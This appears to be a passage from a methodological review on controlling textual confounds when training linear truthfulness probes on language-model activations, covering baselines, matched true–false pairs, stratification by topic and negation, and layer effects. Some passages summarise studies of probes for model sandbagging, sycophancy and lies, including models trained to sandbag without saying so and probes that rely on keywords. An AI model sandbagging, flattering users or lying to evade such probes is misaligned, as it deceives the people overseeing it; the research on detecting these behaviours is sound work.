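The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. For truth it is usually 1, because the statement and enough knowledge of the world determine the label. If a probe has an accuracy of 0.90 on TruthfulQA, where the baseline is 0.689, the share is (0.90 − 0.689)/(1 − 0.689), or 0.68. All the numbers must use the same measure. If the 0.90 were an AUROC, the baseline would be 0.715 and the share 0.65.

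In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares the probes' AUROCs with the six-feature baselines to show what the formula adds and where it misleads.

| Dataset | Baseline | Probes | Gain | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 0.973 | 0.997–0.998 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.89–0.93 |
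| FEVER | 0.578 | 0.921–0.960 | 0.34–0.38 | 0.81–0.91 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.715 | 0.904–0.915 | 0.19–0.20 | 0.66–0.70 |

The comparison is approximate because Aiersilan used 400 items per dataset and chose the false TruthfulQA answers differently, so the probes and the baselines were not tested on the same items. The probe scores may also be a little high, because each is the best score from about 30 layers on a test set of about 80 items.

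HaluEval QA has both the largest share and the smallest gain. Its headroom is only 0.027, so tiny differences in the probe's score change the share a lot. If the probe's AUROC were 0.98 instead of 0.998, the share would drop from 0.93 to 0.26. The FEVER result is much better evidence that a probe detects something beyond wording, although the probe's score is lower on FEVER.

*How High Is 0.6?* found the same instability in probes that predict a user's education level from a conversation. Text alone predicted education level with 97% accuracy. The two published probes were 96% and 93% accurate, which gave them shares of −0.24 and −1.17. The paper recommends comparing raw scores instead when there is so little headroom.

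A probe can have a negative share and still have learned something about truth. On HaluEval QA, a probe that ignored length and had an AUROC of 0.95 would be impressive, but its share would be −0.85. One remedy is to train a classifier on the text features and the activations together, then divide its gain over the baseline by the headroom. With enough data, this version of the share can't be negative, and it measures only what the activations add to the text features.

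### Choosing the strength of the text classifier

The baseline depends on how well the classifier captures the wording. Six features capture only part of it, which makes the baseline too low and the probe's share too high. Setting the ceiling at 1 makes the share too low if the true ceiling is lower, and the two errors may not cancel.

Results on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, show roughly how large the problem is. With two possible labels, Namjoo and colleagues got 56% accuracy from their six features of the second sentence. An earlier classifier, also limited to the second sentence, got about 67% on the harder version with three labels.

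A somewhat stronger option is TF-IDF, which counts all the words in a text and gives rarer words more weight. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used it as a control for probes of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. The TF-IDF classifier had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.97 on two sets of responses from Gemma-3-12B, 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. The paper concludes that Llama's activations contain at least a little information that the text alone does not provide.

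That conclusion seems too strong. A language model computes its activations from the text, so a capable enough reader could extract from the text any information about the label that the activations contain. The gap between the probe and the text classifier reflects both what the model's knowledge and computation contribute, which the researcher wants to measure, and what the simple classifier failed to learn. The classifier's failures alone could easily produce a gap of 0.03.

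Using a large language model as the text classifier would not solve the problem, because it has learned facts about the world and can use them as well as the wording. One TruthfulQA question asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The true answer is that they pass through your digestive system, and the false one is that watermelons grow in your stomach. Anyone can pick the true answer without the question or any cue in the style. Namjoo and colleagues cite a result by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned the small language model Qwen3-4B to choose between the answers without the question. It was right 83% of the time, but some of that accuracy comes from wording and some from knowledge, and we can't tell from the figure how much comes from each.

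The two results put the wording-only baseline on TruthfulQA roughly between 0.689 and 0.83. A probe with 90% accuracy closes 68% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy if the baseline is 0.689, and 41% if it is 0.83. The higher figure is probably too high for a baseline because Qwen could use its knowledge and compare the two answers side by side.

A practical compromise is to report several baselines of increasing strength, such as length alone, then the six features, then n-grams, and to leave out any classifier pretrained on other text. An n-gram classifier trained from scratch can learn only from the training statements. *How High Is 0.6?* recommends nested baselines like these when no single one is clearly right, and recommends fixing them before looking at the probe's score. Researchers who have already seen the score may be tempted to choose the baseline that makes the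 probe look best.

### Removing the textual evidence

A high baseline doesn't establish whether the probe itself relies on the wording. Removing the telltale text and testing the probe again is one way to find out. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) did this for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts or the model's written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The study did not test factual truth, so these numbers don't directly apply to truthfulness probes.

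The study also trained models to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. For bias, probe AUROC was 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, which is close to chance, compared with 0.89. The extra training may have changed the models' activations in other ways, but filtering the text also lowered AUROC.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Removing the most predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper takes this as evidence that the probes count keywords, but a probe that had only lost its keywords should score near 0.5. A value below 0.10 means that the probe usually scored benign prompts as more malicious than malicious ones, so the edited prompts must have contained some other difference that the probe associated with the wrong label.

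Removing the words that predict the label is harder when the label is truth. A researcher can delete an instruction to sandbag and still have a model that sandbags, but deleting a "no" from a statement usually changes whether it is true. With factual statements, it is usually easier to control the wording when writing the dataset than to remove predictive words afterwards.

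## Matching true and false statements

The most direct way to stop wording from predicting the label is to pair each true statement with a false one that differs as little as possible. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" share a template, subject, length and tone, so a probe can't use any of these to tell them apart. In chat data, the true and false examples also have to match in system prompt and in any persona the model plays.

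### Exact pairs from a template

Pairing a true and a false statement about each city balances the cities between the two sets, but not the countries. If the writer picks false countries at random from a list of the world's countries, true statements about large cities will often end in "China", while false ones will end in "Malta" or "Fiji" just as often as in "China". A probe can then score well by recognising the country names. Marks and Tegmark avoided this in their dataset of cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants by drawing each false country with a probability equal to its share of the true statements.

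Random drawing evens out the countries only approximately, partly because a city can't draw its own country. Suppose 20% of the cities are Chinese and every other country has only a few. "China" then ends 20% of the true statements but only about 16% of the false ones, since only the other 80% of cities can draw it. A stricter method is to take the list of true countries and hand the same list out again, so that no city gets its own country back:

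| City | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | France | Japan |
| Lyon | France | Japan |
| Osaka | Japan | France |
| Kyoto | Japan | France |

Each class now contains every city once and every country twice. A classifier that adds up one weight per word gives both classes the same average score, whatever the weights. For logistic regression on word counts, the best weights on this dataset are all zero. The method works as long as no country has more than half the cities.

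Even when both classes use the same words, a text classifier can sometimes separate them by word order. This happens in the "larger than" dataset, where each true statement has a false partner made of exactly the same words. Preventing it requires each word to be equally common in both classes at each position, which is impossible for the largest and smallest numbers in a fixed range.

Reassigning the countries leaves in place the close association between a city and its country, including how often the two appear together in training text. The association can be stronger in other datasets. For statements like "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.95 between truth and text probability, compared with 0.85 for the cities. Some of the association in the translations is visible in the spelling, because a true statement may pair "imaginar" with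 "to imagine", and the words in a random mistranslation rarely look so similar.

A writer can weaken the association by choosing more plausible falsehoods, such as "Baghdad is in Iran" instead of "Baghdad is in China". But if the choice is unrestricted, countries with many well-known neighbours will appear too often in false statements. A compromise is to create the false statements by reassigning the countries in the original list, using the reassignment with the smallest total gap in text probability between true and false partners. Ordinary software can solve this standard assignment problem.

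### Splitting the pairs into training and test sets

A classifier can score below chance on held-out statements even when the full dataset is perfectly balanced. In the table above, suppose a researcher holds out the two Paris statements and trains a classifier on the other six, using only the country name. "France" appears in one true and two false training statements, so the classifier learns to associate it with falsehood. "Japan" appears in two true and one false, so the classifier associates it with truth. It therefore gets both Paris statements wrong. The same happens when any other city is held out, so the overall accuracy is 0%.

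Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, describe this problem in brain imaging. In their example, an experiment has four runs, each with conditions A and B. The signal is 10 in the first trial of each run and 20 in the second, whatever the condition, and A comes first in two of the four runs. A t-test correctly finds no difference between A and B, but a classifier trained on three runs and tested on the fourth is wrong every time. Adding runs doesn't solve the problem, although having many more data points in each run helps.

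For the city statements, a simple remedy is to split the cities into training and test parts first, then reassign the countries separately within each part so that each is balanced on its own. Görgen and colleagues recommend running the full analysis on the design variables as a check. Here that means giving the classifier only the country name, using the same data split, and confirming that its accuracy is about 50%. Such an imbalance may explain why the wording-only classifiers in *How High Is 0.6?* scored slightly below chance on the cities, at 0.46 and 0.45.

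Both members of a pair have to stay on the same side of the split, as in the wording-only audit. Paraphrases of one fact also have to stay together, because repeating an item with the same label across the split inflates the score. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) compared decoders of brain signals with and without the same stimulus on both sides of the split, and every model's average accuracy was higher with the repetition.

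### Matching statements that nobody can rewrite

Researchers often want to use existing text, such as a model's own answers, in which they cannot swap one country for another. They can still select true and false statements that resemble each other. The simplest method is nearest-neighbour matching, which pairs each true statement with the unused false statement closest to it in length and text probability. Researchers measure both in standard deviations so that neither dominates.

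The nearest neighbour may still be far away, as *An Introductory Tutorial on Propensity Score Matching in RStudio* warns, so researchers set a caliper, a maximum difference beyond which they leave a statement unmatched. If lengths have a standard deviation of 5 words and log-probabilities have one of 10, a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations allows differences of up to 1 word in length and 2 in log-probability. A true statement with 12 words and a log-probability of −40 can then match a false one with 13 words and −41, but not one with 12 words and −47 or one with 20 words and −40.

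Coarsened exact matching replaces the caliper with bands. The researcher sorts statement lengths into bands such as 1–5, 6–10 and 11–15 words, does the same for the other features, and matches only statements that fall in the same band on every feature. Keith and colleagues cite a study that used this method, with topics as the features, to compare how often researchers cite articles by authors they perceive as men or as women. The number of band combinations grows quickly as features are added. Six features with three bands each give 729 combinations, so the 1,580 answers in TruthfulQA would average about two per combination, and many would have no match.

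A propensity score reduces all the features to one number. *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching* (Austin, 2010) defines it in medicine as the probability that a subject receives a treatment, given the characteristics measured beforehand. For a truthfulness dataset, it is the probability e that a statement is true, given only its text features. The wording-only classifier already estimates e, so the researcher can match true and false statements with similar values. Among statements with the same e, the features should have the same distribution in both classes. This balance holds for the group, but the statements in a matched pair can still differ. For example, a long answer without a negation can have the same score as a short one with a negation.

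Researchers usually apply the caliper to the logit, ln(e/(1 − e)), and often set it to 0.2 of the logit's standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 1, a statement with e = 0.5 can match statements with e from 0.45 to 0.55, and one with e = 0.9 can match those from 0.88 to 0.92. Using the logit allows smaller differences in e near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability means a large relative change in the odds.

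All these methods discard data. Of 100 statements with e = 0.8, about 80 are true and 20 false, so matching yields about 20 pairs and discards the other 60 true statements. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of matching men and women on physical strength, which excludes most of the very strong and very weak people. This lowers statistical power and limits the range of cases the classifier is trained on.

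Discarding examples to balance a confound can also make a classifier look better than it is. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) tried to predict gender from brain scans while balancing brain size. When they balanced the data by dropping scans, accuracy was higher than expected, and they found through simulations that this method tended to drop the cases that were hard to classify. A probe trained on a matched subset should therefore also be tested on statements that were not selected by matching.

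### Checking the balance

After matching, the researcher compares the two classes on each feature. The usual measure is the standardized mean difference, which *The effect of smoking on latent hazard classes of metabolic syndrome* defines, in a medical setting, as

d = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two groups. If true statements average 12 words and false ones 9, and both standard deviations are 5, d is 3/5, or 0.6. If matching brings the means to 10.4 and 10.1, d drops to 0.06. It helps to keep the original 5 in the denominator. Matching often shrinks the spread as well, and with a standard deviation of 3 the same gap of 0.3 words would give 0.1.

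These values can be converted to AUROC. If a feature is normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, its AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Length alone would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.66 before matching and 0.52 after.

There is no agreed limit for an acceptable difference. *Early Parenting Program as Intervention Strategy for Emotional Distress in First-Time Mothers* cites two guidelines, 0.10 and 0.25, and compares the variances, whose ratio should be close to 1. A fixed limit is hard to defend for small datasets because, with 100 statements in each class, randomly assigned labels would produce an absolute difference larger than 0.1 nearly half the time. *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* suggests comparing each difference with the range that chance would produce if the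 propensity model were right.

Even when each feature is balanced on its own, a combination of features can still predict the label. For example, long answers with a negation and short answers without one might be mostly true, and the other two combinations mostly false. The researcher should therefore refit the wording-only classifier on the matched data, including interactions between features, and check whether its AUROC is close to 0.5.

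### Pruning an existing set of pairs

TruthfulQA already has a true and a false answer to each question, but the two often differ in style. Namjoo and colleagues developed an algorithm called Audit-Prune to select a subset in which their six-feature audit finds almost nothing. It works as follows:

1. Fit the six-feature logistic regression on all pairs. This gives each feature f a weight β_f.
2. For each pair i, compute the gap Δ_if between the true and the false answer on each feature, in standard deviations.
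3. Score the pair with b_i = Σ |β_f|·|Δ_if|, counting only the features on which the pair's gap has the same sign as the average gap in the dataset.
4. Remove the pair with the highest score, fit the classifier again, and repeat until the cross-validated AUROC is at most 0.53.
5. Go through the removed pairs and put back each one that keeps the AUROC at or below 0.53. Repeat until no more fit.

Suppose negation has a weight of 0.8 and length a weight of 0.1, and true answers are generally longer and contain more negation. In one pair, the true answer exceeds the false one by 1.5 standard deviations in negation and 0.4 in length, so the score is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.24. In another pair, the length difference is the same but the false answer has more negation, so only length counts and the score is 0.04. The algorithm removes the first pair and keeps the second. This is meant to make cues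 in opposite directions cancel across the dataset, so the two answers in a remaining pair may still differ a lot in style.

The algorithm kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and put back. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.715 to 0.528 (95% interval 0.503 to 0.557). An AUROC of 0.528 corresponds to a standardized difference of about 0.1 on a single normally distributed feature. Reaching an AUROC this low required refitting the classifier after each removal. When Namjoo and colleagues ranked the pairs only once and removed them in that order, the AUROC never fell below 0.583.

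Pruning removes whole pairs, so it can't make a topic predict the label, but it can change the mix of topics. Only 1 of 10 pairs on politics and 3 of 16 on nutrition remained, compared with 14 of 16 on misquotations.

To test whether the pruned data produce better classifiers, Namjoo and colleagues built two new test sets of 131 pairs each. In the first, they reversed the cues, so the false answers are longer and contain negations and hedges, while the true answers are short positive assertions. In the second, a language model wrote the answers without instructions about style. They then trained logistic regressions on the frozen internal representations of nine models. The table gives the share of pairs in which the true answer scored higher; chance is 0.5.

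| Classifier | Reversed cues: all 790 pairs | Reversed cues: random 476 | Reversed cues: pruned 476 | Natural style: all 790 | Natural style: pruned 476 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Average of all nine models | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
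| Six text features only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Pruning clearly helped on reversed cues, with a statistically significant gain for five of the nine models, and did little or no harm on natural text. But the Llama classifier was still below chance, so it probably still relied on style. In the last row, a classifier that uses only style, trained on data where style barely predicts the label, still gets every reversed pair wrong, because even a tiny weight on style decides the comparison when no other feature counters it.

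The reversed answers may also be oddly worded. A language model wrote them, and one of the examples of good false answers in its prompt begins "Never do ostriches resist burying their heads". Some of the errors may come from this odd wording rather than from reliance on cues. All nine classifiers use small models, and most average the activations over the whole text, so probes on the last token of a larger model could behave differently.

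An older method, adversarial filtering, removes the examples that are easiest to classify. Namjoo and colleagues tested a version called AFLite, which trains 64 logistic regressions on random halves of the data, using text embeddings (vectors from a pretrained language model). Each round removes the 10 pairs whose answers these classifiers predict best. With 476 pairs left, the six-feature AUROC was 0.603 for AFLite, compared with 0.528 for Audit-Prune and 0.715 for a random subset.

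That comparison favours Audit-Prune, since it optimises the measure used to judge it. A stronger objection to adversarial filtering for probe training is that a language model's embeddings can encode truth as well as style, so the filter may remove the statements whose truth is easiest to decode and keep those whose truth the model hardly represents.

### When the match includes truth itself

The same problem affects any matching on a rich representation of the text. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) studies it for effects of language, such as whether positive reviews increase sales. Books and films may differ in sales and in how positive their reviews are, so an analyst wants to compare reviews of similar products. An embedding of the whole review captures the product, but it also captures words like "loved" and "hated", which define the treatment. Positive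 and negative reviews then lie in separate regions, so no positive review has a comparable negative one.

They prove a limit on how much overlap can remain. Let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve when it predicts the label from the representation. For a text with a propensity between α and 1 − α, even the best classifier is wrong with a probability of at least α. If a share q of the texts lies in that range, those texts alone contribute at least q·α to the error rate, so

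q ≤ R/α.

Suppose someone matches true and false statements on their activations, and a probe on those activations is 98% accurate. R is then at most 0.02, so at most 20% of the statements can have a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9. The pairs that remain after applying a caliper will mostly be statements whose truth can't be predicted from the activations, which makes them the worst pairs for training a truthfulness probe. In related simulations, Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2021) found that when an adjustment depends on a text classifier, a more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily give a better adjustment (*Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods*).

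As a remedy, Neubrander and colleagues propose masking the words that define the treatment before computing the representation. In simulations with topic models, an average of 99.98% of documents had propensities outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9 without masking, compared with 1.7% with masking. Masking also reduced the mean squared error of the estimated effect to about 0.003, from 0.0146 with no adjustment. Erasing everything in the representation that linearly predicts the label also restored the overlap, but the error stayed at 0.0146 because the erasure removed the confounders too.

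Masking is harder to apply to truth because no list of words makes a statement true. A rough equivalent for factual statements is to mask the names and numbers and match statements on the remaining text, such as "The city of ___ is in ___". This keeps the template, length and hedges while hiding most of what determines the truth value. It fails for statements such as "No, cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis", where the negation is part of the style but also affects whether the statement is true.

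Matching on text probability can cause much the same problem, even though it is a single number. In the city statements, its correlation with truth is 0.85, which puts the means of the two classes about 3.2 standard deviations apart. If both classes have bell-shaped distributions, only about 11% of the true statements can be paired with a false one of equal probability. For the Spanish translations, where the correlation is 0.95, the figure is about 0.2%. The remaining pairs would consist of surprising truths and plausible falsehoods. They are useful for testing a probe meant to work when likelihood doesn't help, but there may be too few of them to train it. Epidemiologists call this problem overmatching. Using a looser caliper, or deliberately choosing plausible falsehoods when writing the dataset, loses less data.

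Matching can also cover too few features. It balances only the chosen features and any correlated with them, whereas random assignment balances every feature on average, including those nobody thought of. Audit-Prune has a similar limit because it selects pairs until one particular classifier can barely separate true statements from false ones. A different classifier, such as one that uses n-grams, is therefore a better check of the result.

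Exact templates avoid most of these difficulties but create another. If every training statement reads "The city of ___ is in ___", the probe can't learn to ignore phrasing, because phrasing never varies. It may then do well on held-out cities but poorly on the same facts in ordinary prose. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* found that even superficial rewording made truth harder to read from the activations, which gives reason to expect this failure. Writing each pair in several templates adds variety, and using the same templates for the true and false statements keeps the template from predicting the label.

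## Balancing and stratifying by topic, negation and task

Matching can discard most of a dataset. Stratification keeps the statements and changes which ones the researcher compares. Suppose topic A has 90 true statements and 10 false ones, and topic B has 10 true and 90 false. A probe that detects only the topic gives every statement in A a score of 1 and every statement in B a score of 0. AUROC compares each of the 100 true statements with each of the 100 false ones:

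| Comparison | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| True in A, false in B | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | True statement |
| True in A, false in A | 90 × 10 = 900 | Tie |
| True in B, false in B | 10 × 90 = 900 | Tie |
| True in B, false in A | 10 × 10 = 100 | False statement |

A tie counts as half, so the AUROC on the pooled data is (8,100 + 900)/10,000 = 0.90. Within each topic, all 900 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.50. The pooled AUROC is higher only because it also compares statements on different topics.

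### Averaging over strata

With many topics, a researcher will want one overall measure of the probe's performance as well as one for each topic. *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data* handles a similar problem with heart-disease risk scores, which can look good just because older people have more heart disease. Its adjusted measure compares only people of the same age. For a probe, this means comparing true statements only with false statements from the same topic. A topic with n₁ true and n₀ false statements has n₁n₀ such pairs, so it gets a weight of n₁n₀.

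That weight grows with the square of the topic's size, so a large topic can swamp the others. The method of Mantel and Haenszel, which epidemiologists use to combine comparisons across strata, suggests n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀) instead. This grows in proportion to size and gives less weight to lopsided topics. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on 500 true and 500 false statements about cities, and 0.70 on 50 true and 50 false statements about medicines:

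| Weighting | Cities | Medicines | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 250,000 | 2,500 | 0.948 |
| Mantel–Haenszel | 250 | 25 | 0.927 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 0.825 |

The Mantel–Haenszel weights give nearly the most precise average when the probe does no better than chance, because the variance of each topic's AUROC is then (n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12n₁n₀). Equal weights are better for estimating how the probe will perform on a typical topic. None of the three averages shows that the probe is much worse on medicines, so the report should also include each topic's result.

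Stratifying also shows how little evidence a confounded dataset contains. In the first example, if a probe guesses at random, the average of its AUROCs within topics A and B has a standard deviation of about 0.07, compared with 0.04 for the pooled AUROC. A within-topic average of 0.60 could therefore easily be due to chance, even with 200 statements.

Within-stratum AUROC is unaffected by shifts in the score between strata, but these shifts can make a common cut-off fail, as in the two-variable model of truth and style. Researchers should therefore also report accuracy in each stratum at one common cut-off. If they know the stratum of each new statement, they can use a separate cut-off for each stratum, as *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* describes for diagnostic tests.

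Another option is to reweight the statements. *Comparing performance between clinics of an embryo evaluation algorithm* weighted embryos by the mother's age to make clinics with older and younger patients comparable. In the two-topic example, each of the 10 false statements in A would get a weight of 5 and each of the 90 true ones a weight of 5/9, with the reverse in B. Each topic then makes up half of each class, and the topic-only probe drops to 0.50. Unlike the within-topic average, the reweighted AUROC still compares statements across topics, so it is lower for a probe whose scores shift from one topic to another. However, ten statements in each class now carry half of that class's weight.

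A stratum with 60 true statements and no false ones has no pairs to compare, so its AUROC is undefined and its weight under the first two schemes is zero. The researcher should report how many statements fall into such strata, because the average excludes them. The researcher can still report the share of true statements that the probe accepts at the common cut-off. Merging similar strata, such as rivers and lakes, may help, but merging statements from an atlas with a list of health myths would restore the confounding. Writing the missing false statements is better. If every stratum has only one label, truth and the confound are aliased, and no reweighting can separate them.

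### Crossing negation with truth

Someone who writes a new dataset can include every combination of truth and confound in equal numbers, which statisticians call a factorial design. For topic, this just means writing as many true as false statements on each. For negation, every fact needs four sentences:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Paris is in France | Paris is in Japan |
| Negated | Paris is not in Japan | Paris is not in France |

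"Not", "France" and "Japan" each appear once in each column, so no single word predicts the label. The design also balances how closely the city and country are associated, since each column has one sentence that pairs Paris with France and one that pairs it with Japan. In a dataset with only the top row, association and truth would be confounded.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler used data like these in *Truth is Universal* (2024) to explain why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, a failure that Levinstein and Herrmann had reported earlier. They model the activation of statement j in dataset i as

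a_ij = μ_i + τ_ij·t_G + τ_ij·p_i·t_P.

Here μ_i is the average activation of dataset i, τ_ij is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p_i is +1 if the dataset is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is a polarity-dependent truth direction, which reverses when the sentence is negated.

In affirmative statements, then, truth moves the activation along t_G + t_P, and in negated ones along t_G − t_P. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements finds t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the gap between its class means is

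2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²),

so the probe inverts whenever t_P is longer than t_G. Training on both kinds of statement avoids this. The researcher subtracts each dataset's average and fits the two vectors by least squares. If all four kinds of sentence are equally common, the general direction is just the average of the affirmative and negated truth directions, because t_P cancels. *TopoSteer* (2026) relies on a similar cancellation in steering, where researchers add a vector to the activations to change a model's behaviour. A term that reflects which answer the model gives enters with both signs and drops out of the average difference.

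Whether a sentence contains "not" is constant within a dataset, so it is part of μ_i, and subtracting μ_i removes it. t_P therefore doesn't detect the word "not". The product τ·p is +1 for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for the two sentences about Japan. In simple factual statements, the product therefore matches whether the city and country belong together. This means the four-sentence design can't distinguish a polarity-dependent truth direction from a direction for close association, though it keeps both out of t_G.

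*Truth is Universal* reports that the resulting classifier identified simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. On lies that the models produced in 52 more realistic scenarios, its accuracy was about 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for an earlier unsupervised method. The two-direction pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma. Fitting t_G also requires no tuning. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used it for this reason instead of logistic regression, which relied on features that depended on an arbitrary setting.

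Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found the same pattern in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones, where t_G reached 0.954. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. If those two directions are equally long, t_P must be about 1.6 times as long as t_G. Vicidomini also took the differences within true–false pairs, mixing both polarities, and extracted their direction of greatest variation. It lined up almost exactly with t_P (cosine 0.959) and hardly at all with t_G (0.157). So balanced data are not enough if the method selects the largest difference between true and false statements without using which one is true.

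Crossing protects only against the confounds included in the design. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether t_G might be a mixture of features, including some that flip between English and French as t_P flips with negation. The reply was that nobody could rule this out without testing every possible change in the data.

### How the result changes with the layer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the failure on negation is a property of weaker models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using one layer per model. None of the topics transferred in Llama-2-7B, four did in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six did in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar, but the trend is clear. The type of probe made little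 difference in the stronger models.

Poulis and colleagues found that the layer also matters. They probed every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using nine tasks with equal numbers of true and false statements.

| Task | What judging the statement requires | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Paris is in France | 1,594 |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | Paris is not in Australia | 1,594 |
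| F2 | Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 1,594 |
| F3 | Checking two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | 2,000 |
| F4 | Counting among five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy: Rome, Oslo, Milan, Lima, Cairo | 2,000 |
| F5 | Two counts among six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy and 1 in Peru, with six cities listed | 2,000 |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1,000 |
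| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 1,000 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 1,000 |

The formula for the gap explains why Llama-3.1-8B's F0 probes were inverted on F1 at layers 4 to 10 but not later. At layer 7, t_P accounted for far more of the truth-related variance than t_G (0.38 against 0.1), so the gap should be negative. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues analyzed, both accounted for about 0.33, so the gap should be close to zero. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more of the variance than t_P, whose share was falling, and F0 probes worked on F1.

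Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction structure is a stage in the model's processing rather than a general property of how models represent truth. They interpret the early layers as capturing sentence polarity, but close association is a more likely explanation, because a probe that only detected "not" would have an F1 score of 0.5, not 0.

Bao and colleagues used layer 12 or 13 for the two 8-billion-parameter models. Those layers fall in the middle of the transition, so some of the topics that failed to transfer might have succeeded a few layers later. But a layer number, or even a relative depth, doesn't carry over from one model to another. Vicidomini's inverted probe came from halfway through the network (layer 14 of 28), while by the halfway point in Llama-3.1-8B the general direction was already ahead.

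### Harder tasks and added instructions

A probe can work on both affirmative and negated statements and still fail on another task. At layer 25, the F0 probes of Poulis and colleagues worked on F1, F2 and F3 but did much worse on F4 and F5. They probably worked on F3 because the model can check both cities without counting. Training on F3 didn't help with F4 (AUROC 0.57), although a probe trained on F4 reached 0.82. Performance dropped as soon as the list had three cities, and longer lists made it only slightly worse. Similarly, probes trained on one arithmetic operation did worse on two and worse still on three, and those trained on two stayed below 0.65 on three.

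The harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of difficulty and length. They also didn't check whether the model can answer the harder questions. If it miscounts the cities, its activations may encode the wrong truth value, and a probe for truth about the world can't be expected to correct that. Still, the 0.82 shows that the F4 activations contain more usable information than the F3 probe detected.

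Task can be treated as another confound, by including true and false statements from each task in the training set. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) did this with five types of truth, such as empirical facts, logical inferences and facts within fiction, and two kinds of lying, one of which is changing an answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on any one type of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 at detecting lies told to agree with the user, but a probe trained on all the types of truth and lying did well on each of them. A single direction can therefore separate true from false on every task in the training set. However, that direction may be a sum of several task-specific directions, in which case it would not help on a task left out of training.

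Instructions can change the truth direction too. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". For F0 to F2, the truth directions with and without this wrapping were almost perpendicular at some layers. Probes trained on the bare statements also lost much of their accuracy at particular layers when tested on the wrapped ones. Instructions with different wording gave similar directions.

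Much of this shift comes from the format. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference, but removing "Answer:" brought the direction close to that of bare statements again, even with the question still there. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence while keeping "Answer:" also moved the direction, though less. The cosine between two directions is only a rough guide to whether a probe will transfer. Ying and colleagues found that it explained 56% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 98% for a version that ignores dimensions along which the activations hardly vary.

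Asking the model for a judgement can improve how well probes transfer between tasks. Probes trained on A1 had an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0 to F2 with bare statements and 1.0 with instructions. Probes trained on A2 transferred weakly with bare statements but reached 0.96 with instructions. The nonsense sentence did not produce these gains, so the question seems to make the model represent arithmetic and factual correctness more similarly. The question did not fix the poor results on the counting tasks. Anyone training a probe should either use the same prompt in training and use, or pair each prompt with both true and false statements, as with any other confound.

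### Choosing the layer

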